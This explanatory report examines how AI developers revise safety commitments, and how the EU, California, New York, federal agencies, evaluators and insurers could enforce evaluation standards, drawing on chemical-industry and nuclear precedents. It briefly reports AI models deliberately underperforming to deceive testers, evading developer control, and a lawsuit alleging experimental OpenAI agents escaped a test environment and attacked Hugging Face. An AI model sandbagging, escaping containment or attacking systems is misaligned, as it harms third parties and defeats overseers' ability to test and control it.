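Readers missed changes to both Google DeepMind's and OpenAI's policies. Google DeepMind had defined one danger threshold as AI progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates". The next version of its policy replaced "2020–2024 rates" with "historical rates" and dropped the 2x figure, but Google DeepMind described the thresholds as "sharpened" when it announced the new version. OpenAI had promised to continue enabling outside researchers and governments to test its models. In the next version of its policy, it said only that it might do so at its discretion, and none of the 12 items in the changelog mentioned the change.

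Changes to companies' commitments about how they run their evaluations were among the least well announced. Of 58 such changes, 72% were not clearly announced and 41% were not mentioned at all. An outside tester who relied on the announcements could easily hold a company to methods it had already dropped.

### Are the promises getting weaker?

Existing commitments have mostly become weaker. Of the 306 material changes to them, 230 (75%) weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. Zhu counted a change as a weakening if it strengthened a commitment in some ways and weakened it in others, but without those mixed cases the share is still 70%.

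These figures leave out 173 commitments that the companies added. If additions count as changes, weakenings make up only 48% of the total. Meta alone added 57 commitments in its latest revision, more than twice as many as it changed. The 75% therefore does not show that the frameworks as a whole have become weaker. Counting commitments cannot settle whether they have, because some commitments matter more than others. For example, a new promise to review the framework every year would not make up for the loss of a promise to stop training a dangerous model.

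Companies have loosened some of their promises to pause or to withhold a model. Anthropic removed its commitment to pause unilaterally, and Meta replaced "Do not release" with "Deploy with mitigations" for models that reach its high-risk threshold. The *AI Safety Index*'s expert graders also concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had retreated from earlier pledges to pause, in some cases by making them depend on what competitors do.

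Anthropic and Meta announced these changes openly. Anthropic explained that it wanted commitments that were "difficult but still achievable in the current environment", and that some risks required the whole industry to act. This reasoning has some merit, since a company that wrote its thresholds in 2023 was partly guessing. It may also be better to drop a promise in public than to break it quietly. But a commitment gives outsiders little protection if the company can withdraw it as soon as it becomes hard to keep, even if the company is honest about withdrawing it.

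Companies did not clearly announce 70% of the changes that weakened their commitments, compared with 52% of those that strengthened them. On the lenient measure, which only requires a company to mention the topic, the figures were nearly equal, at 33% and 30%. Companies were thus more likely to state the direction of a change when it made them look good. Zhu does not infer that they meant to hide anything. The people who write a changelog may simply be proud of what they added.

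### How far to trust the coding

The figures on silent revision depend on many small judgments. Anthropic's language model Claude made most of them first, coding all 710 commitments according to Zhu's written rules. Zhu then reviewed 244 individually and spot-checked the rest. Later he had Claude repeat the coding three times and re-examined the 249 cases where any repeat disagreed with his own codes.

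Zhu alone designed the measure, wrote the rules and settled the disputes, and no other person independently coded any of the commitments. Two other Claude models coded a sample of 50 as a check. They agreed closely with him on whether a change was material and on its direction. They agreed much less on how well the company had announced the change, with a reliability score of about 0.6, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. That is below the usual minimum of 0.667 for even tentative conclusions.

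Most of these disagreements were about whether a change was "announced" or "partly announced", a distinction on which the 64% depends. Even so, the strict rate was fairly stable. It was 67% before the re-examination, and in the sample it was 58% under Zhu's codes and 52% and 55% under the other models' codes. The lenient rate fell from 53% to 30% during the re-examination, mostly because Zhu reclassified many changes from silent to partly announced. The claim that companies leave most changes unclear is therefore better supported than any exact figure for how many they fail to mention.

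The strict rate fell to 49% when Zhu counted changed sections of a document instead of single commitments, and treated a section as announced if the company had clearly announced any change in it. Claude is Anthropic's product and could be biased in its favour, but there is no obvious sign of this. Anthropic's largest revision has one of the highest shares of weakened commitments in the study.

Anthropic is also the only company in the study to have published redlines, which are copies of the framework with every change marked. It did so for five of its revisions. Zhu traced one of these in full and found five material changes, all of them marked. The accompanying changelog and version history would have left two of the five unclear. A redline takes little work to produce, and readers don't have to trust the company's judgment of what is important, though they do have to work out which of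 the marked changes matter. Anthropic did not publish a redline for version 3.0, its largest revision.

### Are companies becoming more open?

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that developers have become less open overall. It scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, ranging from training data to the effects of a model after release. The average score was about 40, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the average of 37 in 2023.

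Part of this drop comes from changes to the index. Wan and colleagues rewrote the indicators and added several companies with low scores, including xAI and Midjourney, which both got 14. But companies in both editions also scored lower. Mistral lost 37 points, Meta 29, OpenAI 14, Google 6, Anthropic 5 and Amazon 2. The small losses could easily be due to the new indicators, but the large ones probably reflect real changes. Some companies had stopped disclosing things they used to disclose.

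A company's score also depends on how much effort it puts into the index. Wan and colleagues asked each company for a report on its own practices, and those that wrote one scored considerably higher. The researchers had to gather the information themselves for six companies that did not submit a report, including Mistral and Anthropic. Some of the sharp fall in Mistral's score may therefore be due to the missing report, although Anthropic lost only five points without one.

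The index covers much more than testing, and companies were most secretive about their training data, their computing power and how their models are used. Wan and colleagues found that companies usually published evaluation results but often gave too little detail for others to reproduce them. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests. A model trained on the test questions can score well without having the ability the test is meant to measure.

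IBM scored 95 in the transparency index, the highest score in the index's history, and disclosed six things that no other company did. It had scored only 53% in the study of the White House commitments, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did best. Those three were in the middle of the transparency index. The difference makes sense because IBM sells mainly to other businesses, whose lawyers want to know where the training data came from, while the White House commitments were largely about the dangers of the most capable models. A company's rank depends on what the scorers ask, so a good score on general transparency is poor evidence that the company tests its agents well.

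Wan and colleagues suggest that the large developers want to avoid a bad ranking but have little reason to aim for a very good one. That would explain why the five members of the Frontier Model Forum in the index all ended up in the middle. If this is right, publishing a ranking can raise the lowest scores among companies that care about their reputation, but it won't get many of those companies to a score of 95.

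The grades in the *AI Safety Index* do not show much progress either. On a scale up to 4.3, Anthropic scored 2.66, OpenAI 2.28, Google DeepMind 2.01 and Meta 1.32, and the other five companies scored below 1. Of the eight companies also graded in the previous edition, from winter 2025, only Meta got a higher grade, while four got lower grades and three got the same grade. xAI dropped from a D to an F, and for the first time since the first edition it did not answer the institute's survey.

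These grades are weaker evidence than the other scores in this section. The experts could weigh the indicators as they liked, and the institute does not publish their individual grades. It also added two indicators on real-world harm and military use, which could have lowered some companies' grades without any change in their testing. One of the 37 indicators is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit developing superintelligence, which has little to do with whether it keeps its promises. The institute's summaries of what each company disclosed are more useful than its grades.

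Companies can also voluntarily report on themselves under the G7's code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. The code contains 11 commitments on subjects such as risk management and transparency. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, published a comparison of the first reports in September 2025, and the *AI Safety Index* gives companies credit for submitting one. The reporting gives companies a common form for explaining what they have done, which the White House pledge lacked. A submission is evidence that a company is willing to answer questions, but somebody would still have to check the answers.

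## Who can now make AI developers follow an evaluation standard?

The European Union has the strongest formal power to make AI developers follow an evaluation standard. Its AI Office can fine a developer or restrict a model's sale in Europe, and the code of practice it relies on covers how to test models, including those that act as agents. So far the office has preferred private talks. California can fine developers that break their own safety frameworks, and New York soon will be able to, but both let developers choose the tests. The US government has held models back from the market without publishing which tests would satisfy it. As of early December 2026, none of these bodies appears to have penalised a developer for failing to follow an evaluation standard.

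| Gatekeeper | What it can withhold or impose | What it asks about evaluations | Who checks | Action so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Market access, fines of up to 3% of turnover | Reproducible tests with realistic scaffolds and tools, usually including some by outsiders | Its own staff | Private talks, no known penalty |
| California | Up to $1 million per violation | That developers follow their own frameworks and summarise the results | The attorney general, if evidence reaches him | A lawsuit over OpenAI's testing, under older laws |
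| New York, from January 2027 | Up to $1 million, then $3 million per violation | Nearly the same as California | A new state office and the attorney general | None yet |
| US Commerce Department | Release of a model, through export controls | Not public | Not public | Made Anthropic withdraw two models for 19 days |
| Federal Trade Commission | Orders, and fines for breaking them | That public claims are true | Its investigators | Subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic |
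| Embedded evaluators | A favourable report | Whatever they agree with the developer | The evaluators, from inside the company | Too early to judge |
| Buyers and insurers | Sales and insurance cover | Sometimes a model card or an audit | Varies | No known refusal |

### The European code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce large-scale risks, such as a model helping someone build biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks. A voluntary code of practice describes in more detail how to do this. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the code as a tool to help companies comply with the Act. Signing and following the code is a recognised way to show compliance, but it isn't conclusive evidence. A company that refuses to sign must still obey the Act and show the EU's AI Office in some other way that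 it complies.

Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories. The part on safety applies to few companies. The people who led the drafting wrote in a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu that they had assumed only about 5 to 15 would be covered.

That part of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) covers testing methods in more detail than the American laws described below. Before releasing a model, signatories must run valid and reproducible evaluations. Testers need expertise in both AI and the risk being tested, enough computing power to repeat runs, and engineers who can find software bugs or refusals that artificially lower the score. Testers should also have access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. For most risks,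 at least 20 business days is appropriate for designing, running and analysing a test.

The rules on elicitation matter most for agents. A developer must draw out a model's abilities at least as well as the people who might misuse it could. The developer must also test the model in the way customers are likely to use it, for instance with an equivalent scaffold and the same tools. A developer that sold a coding agent with a good scaffold but tested it only with a worse one would break this rule. Developers must also reduce the chance that a model deceives its testers, for example by deliberately doing badly.

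Much still depends on judgment, because the appendix on evaluations does not say how many attempts to make or list the settings that a developer must record. It also often calls for "state-of-the-art" methods, which two companies can interpret differently. The duties fall on developers of models, who have to consider software that others may foreseeably build the model into. A start-up that turns somebody else's model into a coding agent would usually have no duties under this part of the code.

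Signatories must also have qualified independent evaluators test the model, and may not store or analyse the evaluators' test runs without permission. A signatory can skip external testing if the new model scores no higher than an accepted older one on suitable benchmarks and shows no other sign of greater risk. It can also do so if it searched early for qualified evaluators, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, but failed to appoint any. These exceptions are reasonable, but a reader who finds no external evaluator in a model report can't tell whether the signatory qualified for one of them.

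The code may also help officials notice when companies weaken their promises. A company that updates its safety framework must explain how and why in a changelog, and must give the AI Office the unredacted text within five business days. The text is probably more useful than the changelog, since the study of silent revisions found that companies' own explanations left most changes unclear. Officials can compare the new text with the previous version and identify the changes themselves. A company must also assess at least once a year whether it has followed its framework, and record any failures.

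### Talks first, fines later

These duties have applied since August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now request information, demand access to a model and order a company to reduce a risk. WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's blog, puts the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company that refuses a request for information can be fined for the refusal alone, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

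For a company with €20 billion in turnover, a fine of 3% of turnover would be €600 million. Few companies would risk that to save money on extra test runs if they thought the AI Office would impose it. Under the American law on reporting clinical trial results, large fines have had little effect because nobody expects to pay them.

The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes "technical compliance dialogues" as the AI Office's first tool of choice. If these talks are not sufficient, the Office may use its formal powers, which include asking a company to withdraw or recall a model.

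A dialogue between the AI Office and a developer could work, as the FDA's warning letters about missing trial results seem to have done. But anyone could check whether those results had appeared, whereas only the AI Office and the developer know what they discussed. If the developer improves its tests as a result, outsiders may never find out, and other developers can't learn from the changes.

Before August, Lawfare argued that the AI Office's first months of enforcement would affect how seriously companies took the code. Four months into enforcement, the office does not appear to have announced a fine or restricted a model.

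### California makes companies keep their own promises

California's SB 53 became law in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It requires each of these companies to publish a safety framework and comply with it (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025).

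Voluntary promises about testing become enforceable. If a company promises in its framework to run every hacking test five times but runs each only once, the attorney general can sue. The attorney general could also sue if the company broke a promise to follow STREAM or NIST's draft practices. But the company decides what to promise. It has to describe its approach to incorporating national and international standards and industry best practices, but the law does not name any standard it must adopt.

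*Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group ARI, argues that a company could write that it does "essentially nothing" about these risks, and could drop any commitment by publishing a new policy. The law requires a justification within 30 days of a material change, but it sets no test for whether the justification is good enough. ARI was describing the worst case, and the leading developers' frameworks contain many specific promises. Still, if a company can be fined only for breaking its own promises, its lawyers have a reason to remove some and make others vaguer.

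When a large developer releases a new model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results, and disclose how much outside evaluators were involved. It does not have to report the number of runs, the scaffold or the grader. The law encourages companies to match the industry's best practices in these reports but explicitly does not require them to. The leading developers already publish much more, so the rule will mostly affect large companies that would otherwise publish nothing.

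The law covers agents through its definition of catastrophic risk. The definition includes a model carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control, if either could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. A developer could hardly assess these risks without testing agents, but it can decide how to test them.

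### Who would notice a violation in California?

SB 53 does not require an audit. The state's Office of Emergency Services receives reports of serious incidents, and usually a confidential quarterly summary of the risks from models a company uses internally. Neither would normally reveal that a company had run a published test badly.

The best evidence may come from the companies' own staff, since the people who ran a test know whether the published description of it is accurate. The law protects employees who work on these risks if they report a violation to the attorney general, and it requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel.

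*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, defends California's approach as a way to gather evidence while policymakers are still uncertain about the risks. It also concludes that the state needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models. The people who could do this work are in demand. Since contributing to the report, one writer has joined the Office of Emergency Services and another has joined Anthropic.

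In February 2026 a watchdog group claimed that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI disputed this, according to Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim* (2026). No fine appears to have followed. In September the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) said that the state was monitoring the AI industry's compliance with its laws more broadly.

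The maximum fine is $1 million per violation. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in that much in about 26 minutes. Bad publicity and the cost of a lawsuit would probably matter more to such a company than the fine, unless the state could prove many separate violations.

### New York dropped its replication rule

New York's legislature first passed a stricter law. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) required large developers to record their tests in "sufficient detail for third parties to replicate the testing procedure", where reasonably possible. Developers had to keep these records while the model was in use and for five years afterwards. They did not have to publish the records, but an investigator who obtained them could have had someone repeat a test. The bill also banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of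 critical harm, and allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

That version never took effect. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a replacement on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The final text, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, contains neither the replication rule nor the ban, and it cuts the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million.

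Most of what remains closely follows SB 53, but a New York framework must describe "in detail" how the company handles each subject, while California requires the company to describe only how it approaches it. A one-line answer could therefore be riskier in New York.

New York also requires large developers to file a disclosure statement before they develop, release or operate a frontier model in the state. The statement must give the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, but it doesn't have to include anything about testing. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day.

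The new office in the state's Department of Financial Services that will run the scheme could matter more. Developers will pay its costs, and it can write rules, including new reporting requirements that would help safety and transparency. It could therefore require a standard form for test results, or a machine-readable record of each agent's scaffold and limits, without a new law. It does not have to do any of this, but it is the only American body described here with explicit power to make a reporting standard for frontier models binding.

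### Congress could override the states

Federal law can override SB 53, and members of Congress have been drafting laws that would. In June, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described a House draft from one Republican and one Democrat that would override state AI laws for three years. In September, Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reported that Senate negotiators also wanted to override state AI laws. Their draft would impose a duty of care on developers and let the federal government block unsafe models.

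Neither draft appears to have become law, so the state rules stand for now. A federal law that overrode them would not necessarily reduce the pressure on developers, because a federal power to block a release would be a far stronger threat than a $1 million fine. But that power would improve testing only if officials looked at how a company had tested the model.

### Federal access before release

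The federal government has already used something like this power. An executive order in June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order explicitly creates no licensing requirement. But on 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, which Lawfare published in October, argues that this amounts to licensing in practice.

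The argument is persuasive about the pressure on companies. A developer that has seen a rival lose its best products for 19 days will probably not treat the next request from the US government as optional. No journal or research funder can threaten a loss that large.

But people who apply for a licence can normally read the conditions. In November, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* that officials would not release information about their testing framework. Developers may learn privately what the government wants to see, but independent testers and the public can't tell whether it asks for several runs per task, a strong scaffold or anything else in the published standards. The June withdrawal also gave companies no clear reason to test better, because export controls restrict who can receive a technology and don't address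 how well the developer tested it.

The government could fairly easily connect export controls to AI 800-2. NIST, which drafted AI 800-2, is part of the Commerce Department, which used export controls against Anthropic. The department could offer a faster review to developers that follow the practices in AI 800-2, but there is no public sign that it has done so.

AI companies may gain more say over the rules. Duball reported in October that they were beginning to adopt a self-regulatory safety framework that President Trump set out (*OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*). If the framework lets companies choose and judge their own tests, it will be more like the voluntary White House commitments of 2023 than a licence.

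### When a claim about testing is deceptive

A company can also face legal action for misleading the public about its tests. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a general ban on deceptive business practices, which applies to AI companies without any AI-specific law. The FTC has to show that a claim was likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that mattered to their decisions. It usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive claim, but it can obtain an order against the company and seek fines if the company violates that order.

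Regulators have already used laws like this against claims about AI test results. In 2025 the FTC brought a case against Workado, which had advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. The FTC alleged that independent testing had found the detector only 53% accurate on general text. The resulting order prohibits Workado from making accuracy claims without reliable evidence.

A settlement in Texas dealt in more detail with how a company should report its results. Pieces Technologies sold hospitals software that summarises patients' records, and advertised a rate of less than one "severe hallucination" per 100,000. In 2024 the state's attorney general alleged that this was probably inaccurate. The settlement's terms are close to a two-item reporting guideline backed by the government. If Pieces advertises such a figure, it must explain what the figure means and how it was calculated,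 or have an independent auditor support it.

Both companies were small and had made precise claims in their advertising. A large developer's statement about "rigorous testing" would be harder to prove false. The FTC is nevertheless investigating the largest developers. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (October 2026) that the agency was seeking documents on incidents and safeguards.

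State attorneys general have gone to court sooner. In June, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI, according to SiliconANGLE's *Florida AG sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). Florida alleges that ChatGPT can harm users and that OpenAI did not make the dangers clear. That case is mainly about a consumer product, but California filed a second lawsuit in November about how OpenAI tests agents.

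### California's case over an agent test

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that in July 2026, hundreds of agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped a flawed testing environment and attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days. According to the complaint, OpenAI had removed or left out safeguards for its experiments and learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it.

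The state also alleges that OpenAI had assured the public that it kept these sessions under strict control and constant oversight, but that it ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped. No court has ruled on these allegations. The attack had also drawn attention from other states. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes a group of 15 that wanted answers from the company.

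The complaint's title page cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. These older laws may expose OpenAI to larger penalties. California allows a penalty of up to $2,500 for each act of unfair competition, and courts have some discretion over how to count the acts. If a court counted a misleading statement once for each of 10,000 customers, the maximum would be $25 million, or 25 times the limit for one violation of SB 53. An unfair-competition claim can also rest on a breach of another law, so a breach of SB 53 could still support the claim.

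This lawsuit could influence testing practice even though it does not depend on a published evaluation standard. If the case goes to trial, a court may have to consider how a careful developer contains an agent during a test, and may have to do so before the international network of government institutes has issued guidance on sandboxes. If the parties settle instead, the terms might require OpenAI to improve its containment without setting a rule for other developers.

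Under laws against deception, a company that describes its oversight in detail takes on much more legal risk than one that publishes nothing, because investigators can compare its description with the facts. These laws therefore work best alongside a duty to publish. SB 53 combines the two by requiring reports and banning materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith.

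### Evaluators inside the companies

Two developers have recently let outside evaluators work much more closely with them. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six people from METR would have access similar to that of its employees, and compared them to the examiners who work inside banks. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

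Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. OpenAI's four assessors each work within an agreed scope and publish independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication, which could matter a great deal if an unfavorable report is due just before a release.

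Evaluators with this kind of access could check things that a model report can't prove, such as whether the company tried 20 scaffolds and reported only the best, whether it changed the model after the tests, and whether a worrying result affected the decision to release the model. How much they see will depend on the access they get in practice, and outside evaluators have often had limited information and little time.

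This is the closest AI developers have come to the expert check at *BMJ Open*, but the specialist there worked with an editor who could reject the paper. Anthropic can release the model even if METR publishes a critical report. The comparison with banks has the same weakness, because bank examiners work for a regulator and the bank can't dismiss them, whereas a developer that invited evaluators in can presumably decide not to renew the arrangement.

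Evaluators who rely on a company for access have a reason to stay on good terms with it, even if they take no money from it. METR now has such access at two of the leading developers and would lose a lot if either withdrew it. However, a developer that withdrew access soon after a critical report would attract the attention it wanted to avoid. The first few reports, and what the companies black out in them, should give a better idea of how independent the evaluators are.

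The EU code could strengthen the evaluators' position. A developer that signed the code but then denied its evaluators access and found no qualified replacements might have to explain itself to an office that can impose fines. But the code leaves a lot of room to dispute how much access is adequate, and it does not give any particular evaluator a right to access.

### Buyers and insurers

A large customer could refuse to buy an agent unless the seller had tested it to a particular standard. The US government has taken a small step toward this. In December 2025 the White House budget office issued guidance, mainly about political bias, that told federal agencies to obtain basic documents from suppliers of language models, including a model card or something similar. A supplier can often hand over a document it has already published, and the agency does not have to check it against STREAM or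 NIST's draft.

No public contract seems to require a supplier to follow either of those standards when it tests an agent. Private contracts may do so, but companies rarely publish them. Law firms and testing companies often predict that buyers will soon insist on evidence of good testing. They may be right, but they sell the help that suppliers would then need, and their predictions don't show that any buyer has rejected a supplier for lacking such evidence.

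Insurers want agents to work safely because they pay when something goes wrong. Some have responded by avoiding the risk. Since January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, has offered general liability clauses that exclude harm caused by generative AI. These exclusions apply however carefully a company tested its agent, so they do not reward good testing.

A start-up called the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company has written a standard for AI agents, AIUC-1, and offers insurance tied to audits against it. Companies that want the insurance therefore have a reason to follow the standard. But the insurance mostly suits businesses that sell agents to other businesses, and a large developer can do without it. The start-up also earns more when more customers pass the audits, although the insurers behind its policies will lose money if the audits are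 too lenient.

### Courts and research funders

Courts can give a voluntary standard legal weight without any new law. In negligence cases, judges and juries often treat an industry's standards as evidence of what a careful company would have done. If an agent deleted a customer's records, the customer could point out that the developer had skipped a widely accepted test. A developer that had followed the standard could cite that in its defence. No ruling appears to have relied on a standard for evaluating AI agents yet, but the main documents are very new.

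Research funders could act much faster. The US National Institutes of Health raised compliance partly by delaying grant payments, and a funder of AI research could similarly withhold money until researchers had published the logs of their agent tests. No major funder appears to require grantees to follow a standard for agent evaluations. Such a requirement would cover many of the academics who build the benchmarks that OpenAI and Google use, but not the companies themselves, which pay for their own research.

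## How far does the record from science predict what AI companies will do?

The record from science is a better guide to what will fail with AI companies than to what will work. Public promises and checklists that nobody verified changed little at journals, and a leading voluntary programme in the chemical industry failed in much the same way. The successes are harder to transfer, because most relied on an editor who could reject a paper. AI developers have some advantages over medical researchers, mainly that there are few of them and they can repeat their tests.

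### Publishing without an editor

At *BMJ Open*, authors received the list of missing details from an editor who had not yet accepted their paper. An AI developer publishes its model report on its own website when it chooses. An outside expert could write a similar list about the report, but the developer could leave the report unchanged.

The registries where sponsors post trial results are a closer parallel to AI companies' situation than journals are. A drug company doesn't have to persuade an editor before it posts results on ClinicalTrials.gov, and no one has ever been fined under the American law that requires it to post them. Sponsors posted about 41% of results on time. That rate is probably a more realistic guide to what AI developers will do than the near-perfect compliance at the orthodontics journal whose editor returned papers until they complied.

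Competition is another reason to expect less from AI companies. A detailed account of how a developer got the best performance out of its model could help a rival, but knowing the number of runs or the human experts' qualifications would hardly help. McCaslin and colleagues consulted people familiar with how the major AI companies test for chemical and biological risks, and changed or removed the criteria these people flagged as sensitive. They also wrote example answers and found that many criteria could be met in a few sentences. But drug companies also compete, and they were more likely than universities to post their results on time.

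Fear of embarrassment may discourage disclosure more than fear of losing secrets. A company that admits to a weak test looks worse than a rival that says nothing, even if the rival's test was weaker. A rule that applied to every developer would mostly remove this problem, but a voluntary standard leaves it in place.

### A pledge without audits

Trade associations have tried to get around this by having all their members adopt the same code. These programmes are in some ways a better comparison than journals, because the members are competing companies that control what outsiders learn about them.

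The best-studied example is Responsible Care, which the main American association of chemical companies created in 1989. Five years earlier, an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people. Polls showed that most of the public did not distinguish between chemical companies, so each company had a reason to care how the others behaved. AI developers are in a similar position, since a disaster caused by one company's agent would probably bring regulation for all of them.

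Members had to adopt ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes required procedures but set no targets for pollution. A company could meet the requirement for "ongoing reduction of wastes" by using less office paper. Each company assessed its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the result. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel members that persistently ignored the codes, but it never did so in the programme's first decade.

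In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox tested whether the programme reduced pollution. They used data on 3,606 chemical plants from 1987 to 1996, available because US law requires many factories to report how much of each listed toxic chemical they release. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, then scored each plant on the difference between its actual emissions and those expected for its size and line of business, so a plant did not score badly just because it was large.

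Companies that polluted more than expected were more likely to be members, and members then improved more slowly than non-members. Emissions across the industry fell by nearly half, but after 1990 non-members began improving faster while members continued at about their old pace.

King and Lenox are cautious about claiming that members did worse. The difference was no longer statistically significant when they controlled for fixed differences between companies. That check is weak because it can detect an effect only from companies that joined or left during the period. Members may also have reported their emissions more thoroughly, which would have made them look dirtier. But none of the analyses showed that membership helped.

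Responsible Care may have done more for safety. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants from 1988 to 2001. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2014), in *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, report that this study found fewer accidents among members, but they found no such benefit themselves for 1995 to 2010. An early effect on accidents but not on pollution would make sense, because an explosion damages the company's own plant, while neighbours bear much of the harm from pollution. AI developers similarly have good commercial reasons to test whether a coding agent works, but weaker ones to test whether it could help an attacker, so they are probably less likely to follow a voluntary standard for the second kind of test.

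### Outside audits and the threat of expulsion

ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management, appears to have worked better. To be certified, a facility reviews its environmental practices, writes a plan, names the people responsible for it and sets out how it will correct problems. Like Responsible Care, the standard requires procedures and sets no limit on pollution, but certification normally involves an outside auditor who returns every year. Setup and auditing cost from $25,000 to more than $100,000 per facility.

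Potoski and Prakash, in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, compared 151 certified American facilities with 3,558 uncertified ones. They measured the share of months in 2000 and 2001 in which regulators listed each facility as violating air pollution rules. Because facilities chose whether to get certified, they modelled that choice using past violations, inspections and other characteristics, and adjusted the comparison accordingly. They estimate that certification reduced the time spent in violation by about seven percentage points, or 25 days a year.

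The 25-day estimate is far from a direct observation and depends heavily on that adjustment. The reported averages are 11.4% for certified facilities and 12.5% for the rest, a difference of only four days a year. (These averages are also hard to reconcile with the reported 11.4% for the whole sample.) The adjustment may well be right, since facilities with patchy records were the most likely to join.

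Outside audits are the most obvious explanation for the difference between the two programmes. A Responsible Care member that did nothing could still report progress, whereas an ISO 14001 facility had to satisfy an auditor. Potoski and Prakash present this explanation as a conjecture, though regulators and plant managers repeatedly told them that the audits helped to prevent shirking.

In principle, expelling poor performers protects the value of the label. If they can stay in a programme, customers and regulators learn very little from membership, and good companies have less reason to join. An association also needs audits to know whom to expel. But expulsion doesn't explain why ISO 14001 did better than Responsible Care. Responsible Care could expel members but didn't, and ISO 14001 seems to have had no penalty for members that fell short, apart from the need to renew the certificate.

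The two studies also measured different things. King and Lenox measured pollution, much of which was legal. Potoski and Prakash measured compliance with laws that government inspectors were already enforcing, and they do not claim that ISO 14001 would work if those laws were weaker. The certificate may mainly have helped companies obey laws that the government would otherwise have punished them for breaking.

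Responsible Care later made outside audits compulsory, from 2005, which allowed a more direct test of their effect. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared members with non-members before and after the change, using data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. It found no discernible effect on emissions, on average. Li and colleagues also found no significant effect on accidents at 1,460 facilities. They cite a 2013 draft by Vidovic and colleagues as evidence that the audits reduced pollution, but the published version does not support that.

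These results are a reason not to expect much from audits alone. The auditors certified a company's management practices, but a company can have good procedures on paper and still pollute. The expert at *BMJ Open*, by contrast, checked the manuscript itself. An auditor who only confirmed that an AI developer had a procedure for reviewing its graders could easily miss a grader that passes an agent for doing nothing.

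The American nuclear industry had a stronger arrangement. King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care, which failed, with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body that inspected its members' plants. Joseph Rees studied the institute in detail and judged it highly successful. It had few members, regulation limited the competition between them, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could punish those that ignored the institute. The institute twice passed its findings to the commission, which in one case ordered a shutdown.

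Frontier AI also has few companies, but they compete fiercely. The EU's AI Office could play the commission's role if evaluators brought it their findings and it acted on them. If no regulator is willing to do that, the chemical industry is the better comparison.

### A small industry with plenty of staff

There are so few leading developers that checking their reports would not take many people. Suppose ten companies each publish six model reports a year, and each report covers 20 tests. The specialist at *BMJ Open* needed about 11 minutes per item. At that pace, checking 23 items for every test would take about 5,000 hours a year, the work of roughly three full-time employees. If two people scored each test independently, as Reed and colleagues did for most of the tests they examined, the work would take about six employees.

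So a lack of checkers is unlikely to be the main obstacle. It is harder to find someone with the authority to enforce the standards. A journal loses almost nothing by rejecting one paper out of thousands, but a regulator that blocks one of the few leading models will face pressure from the developer's customers, investors and possibly home government. Developers know this, which makes the threat of being blocked less credible.

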